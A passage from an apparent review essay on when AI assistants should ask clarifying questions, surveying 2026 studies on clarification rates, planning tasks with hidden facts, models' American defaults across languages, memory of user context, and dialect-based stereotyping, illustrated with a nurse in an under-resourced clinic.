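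An AI system may also misinterpret what people do. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) describes a system that learns local prescribing practices from doctors' past choices. Doctors choose partly based on which drugs are available and what patients can afford, so the system may mistake the effects of a shortage for a medical preference. If the clinic later got a better drug, the system might keep recommending the worse one.

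Most people are also less predictable than the person in the game. Calculating the best joint strategy assumes that the person and the machine can agree on it in advance, which the 2016 paper calls infeasible in reality. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers methods for the two to learn separately, but the person still has to follow a learning algorithm.

An AI system often has to serve more than one party, as a clinic's system serves the nurse, the child and the ministry that pays for the drugs. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) points out that known impossibility results about voting apply here too. Someone who expects the machine to add up everybody's wishes may exaggerate their own, as a ministry might overstate how much it objects to an expensive drug. People usually lose something themselves when they act in ways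 that mislead the machine, which reduces the temptation.

Scale used to be another serious objection. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work had mostly handled about ten possible goals in tiny simulated worlds, while its method handles about 10^400. Language models can also avoid this problem by writing out a few likely possibilities in words. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes five readings of an ambiguous request, weighs them, imagines the user's answers to possible questions, and asks a question only if that is better than acting without asking. But if all five readings assume there is a hospital, the model will not ask whether there is one.

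### Do language models ask?

Older models almost never asked for clarification on their own. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply given the questions to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

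Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask questions even less often. The same could happen in services like ASHABot and FarmerChat, which also supply the model with documents. A passage on treating fever can make a question look answerable even though it doesn't include how far the user is from a hospital.

A later test, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), removed the key detail from each prompt. Five models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 34% of cases. They answered the rest, and made more mistakes than when the prompts were complete.

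Knowing which question to ask is harder. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, and hid several facts that only the user knew. Some of these facts would change the best plan, while others only sounded as if they would. In one task, the best plan depended on vehicle 1 having to be back by 10:00, but not on vehicle 2 having to be back by 10:40. The researchers used software to calculate exactly which facts mattered.

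| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Last plan unworkable, after up to two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% |

When the models received all the facts at the start, only 5 to 28% of their plans were unworkable, so their main difficulty was finding out the facts. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52% of the relevant facts and 32 to 41% of similar but irrelevant ones. On the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task, more than on the small ones, but learned only 37% of what it needed.

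The test is stricter than most conversations because the simulated user answered only questions about particular things. A model that asked "any other constraints?" learned nothing, while a real user might well answer that if she knew what counted as a constraint. However, the models recovered partly because the simulated user rejected bad plans, which real users may not always be able to do. For example, a dispatcher can see that a driver won't be back in time, but a nurse may not notice that a dose is wrong.

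Letting models reason for longer doesn't seem to help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models asked fewer questions when they did, apparently because they spent the extra effort on improving the answer. In a simulated kitchen, where the assistant had to cook while respecting preferences the user hadn't mentioned, the researchers' own method satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, against 44% for a model specially trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an assistant that always asked, by about six percentage points. When users could easily correct a finished answer, the method often didn't ask at all, which makes sense for a recipe but not for an injection. The users in these experiments were also language models, and real users may answer less helpfully.

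Telling a model to ask clarifying questions has given mixed results. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models given this instruction either asked every time or asked questions too vague to help. They propose two separate rewards, one for asking only when a request is ambiguous and one for asking questions whose answers make the correct response more likely. In the long tasks of *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 often asked unnecessary questions, while Google's Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little.

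*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models made worse diagnoses when instructed to ask follow-up questions. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer instruction to ask focused questions when needed, state assumptions and check the request for mistakes. All four models given this instruction scored higher on a test of medical answers, but the gain may have come from its other parts rather than the questions.

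Some questions also can't be answered in a poor clinic. *MedClarify* (2026) tested a model on written cases, hiding one kind of information at a time. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 20 percentage points without laboratory results and by 7 without symptoms. The most valuable question would therefore often be about a laboratory result, but the nurse has no laboratory. A good system would have to ask about what she can observe instead, and say how much less certain its advice had become.

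### Which country does the model assume?

When a user doesn't name a country, models often guess it from the language of the prompt. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven American and Chinese models on 60 short prompts about matters such as unemployment insurance, written in English and Chinese, with no country named. When told to give a single answer, the models described American rules in 75% of their English answers and China's rules in 53% of their Chinese answers. Without that instruction, many answers compared countries or stayed general, but all seven models still leaned the same way. A Chinese speaker who has lost her job in Germany could therefore get advice about the wrong country's benefits.

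Models also give American answers to questions asked in other languages. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman et al., 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages with questions such as what the emergency telephone number is. Outside English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, although it was locally correct only 26% of the time. This difference overstates the harm, because models most often gave the right local answer and needlessly added the American one. In 6.5% of responses, the American answer replaced the local one. For example, a model asked in French when "the constitution" was signed gave the date for the US Constitution.

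Within a language, models favoured countries with more speakers. In French, they overrepresented France and neglected Haiti and Mali. A nurse in Mali who writes in French gives the model some information about where she is, but not enough to identify her country.

### What happens when users state their circumstances?

Models are much better at using local facts than at seeking them out, as the planning tasks showed. In *The Culture Within* (2026), researchers told Llama, Gemma and Qwen models which values mattered in a situation abroad. The models' advice improved by 11 to 23 points for values further from their defaults, such as tradition, but by only 2 to 6 points where the value was close to the politeness they recommend anyway.

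Users outside English-speaking countries therefore have to supply context that others can leave out, which is another form of alignment debt. Supplying context can also make answers worse. When the researchers stated a norm that contradicted the documented local one, most answers followed the stated norm and were plainly wrong. A model should usually rely on what the nurse says about her own clinic, but if the information it receives is out of date, it will give wrong answers confidently.

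Naming the country doesn't entirely remove the American default either. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that when the prompt named the country, American answers made up a larger share of the remaining mistakes in more accurate models.

### Remembering the answer

Memory greatly reduces the loss from asking questions. If the nurse uses the service 100 times a year and it remembers her answer about the hospital, the question causes a loss of 5 only once. If the model never asks and instead guesses with 98% confidence, the expected loss is 2 each time, or 200 over the year. Even a developer who cared only about the average user should then have the model ask everyone once. The charity could do better by entering each clinic's drugs, equipment and nearest hospital itself, so that nobody had to ask the nurse.

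Knowing about other users helps too. In the simulated kitchen, examples of other people's preferences raised the share of a new user's preferences that the assistant satisfied from about 50% to 56%.

But a remembered fact can become outdated. If the nurse moves to a hospital with oxygen, a system that remembers she has none may give advice for her old clinic without saying why. If staff share a phone, one person's question about an HIV test may also affect the answers another person gets, or appear on the screen. A permanent memory would also give health workers more reason to avoid subjects such as domestic violence, as one ASHABot user already did. A memory that held facts about the clinic but nothing about the people in it would avoid much of this, especially if staff could read, correct and delete those facts.

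### Guessing from names, voices and dialects

A system can also guess a user's situation from how she writes or sounds, which requires nothing from her but may amount to stereotyping. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), speech models that adapted more to a speaker's gender on request also tended to stereotype more when gender was irrelevant. Stating the speaker's gender improved the adaptation but made the stereotyping worse.

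Dialect can have similar effects. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, although the text never mentioned race. A smaller and more recent test, *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), found little difference in the jobs models assigned, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku gave speakers of African American English names like Deshawn and Jamal, which it never gave to speakers of standard English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that telling a model that someone speaks a dialect increased its bias more than showing it text in that dialect. So a nurse who explains her background to get better advice could get worse treatment.

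These results are hard to combine because the tests used different models and cues. They do suggest that when a user writes in an unfamiliar dialect or language, a system should ask about the user's situation rather than assume it. For example, a message in Hausa is a good reason to check whether there is a hospital nearby, but it doesn't show that there isn't one.

### Users who don't know what to mention

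A specific question helps when a user wouldn't think to mention an important fact. The nurse may never mention the hospital, because everyone she works with knows how far away it is. She can easily answer "Can the child get to a hospital today?", whereas "Tell me about your situation" leaves her to guess what matters. Even people who object to an answer often don't supply the missing fact. When the planning model of Tang and colleagues showed real people a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary simulated user left the fact out only 7% of the time, so developers who test with simulated users will overestimate how much their systems learn from real people.

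Wang and Suresh point out that frequent questions are a burden, especially on newcomers who don't know the official terms. They suggest that a system that can't ask should state at the start which country its answer covers. The same would work for the clinic, with a first line such as "This assumes the child can reach a hospital today." Suppose the burden of reading that line is 1 instead of 5. Then even the model that is 98% sure should include it, as long as more than half of the people the line doesn't fit notice and say so. The nurse would probably notice a line about the hospital, but she might not notice one that named a drug by a brand she had never seen.
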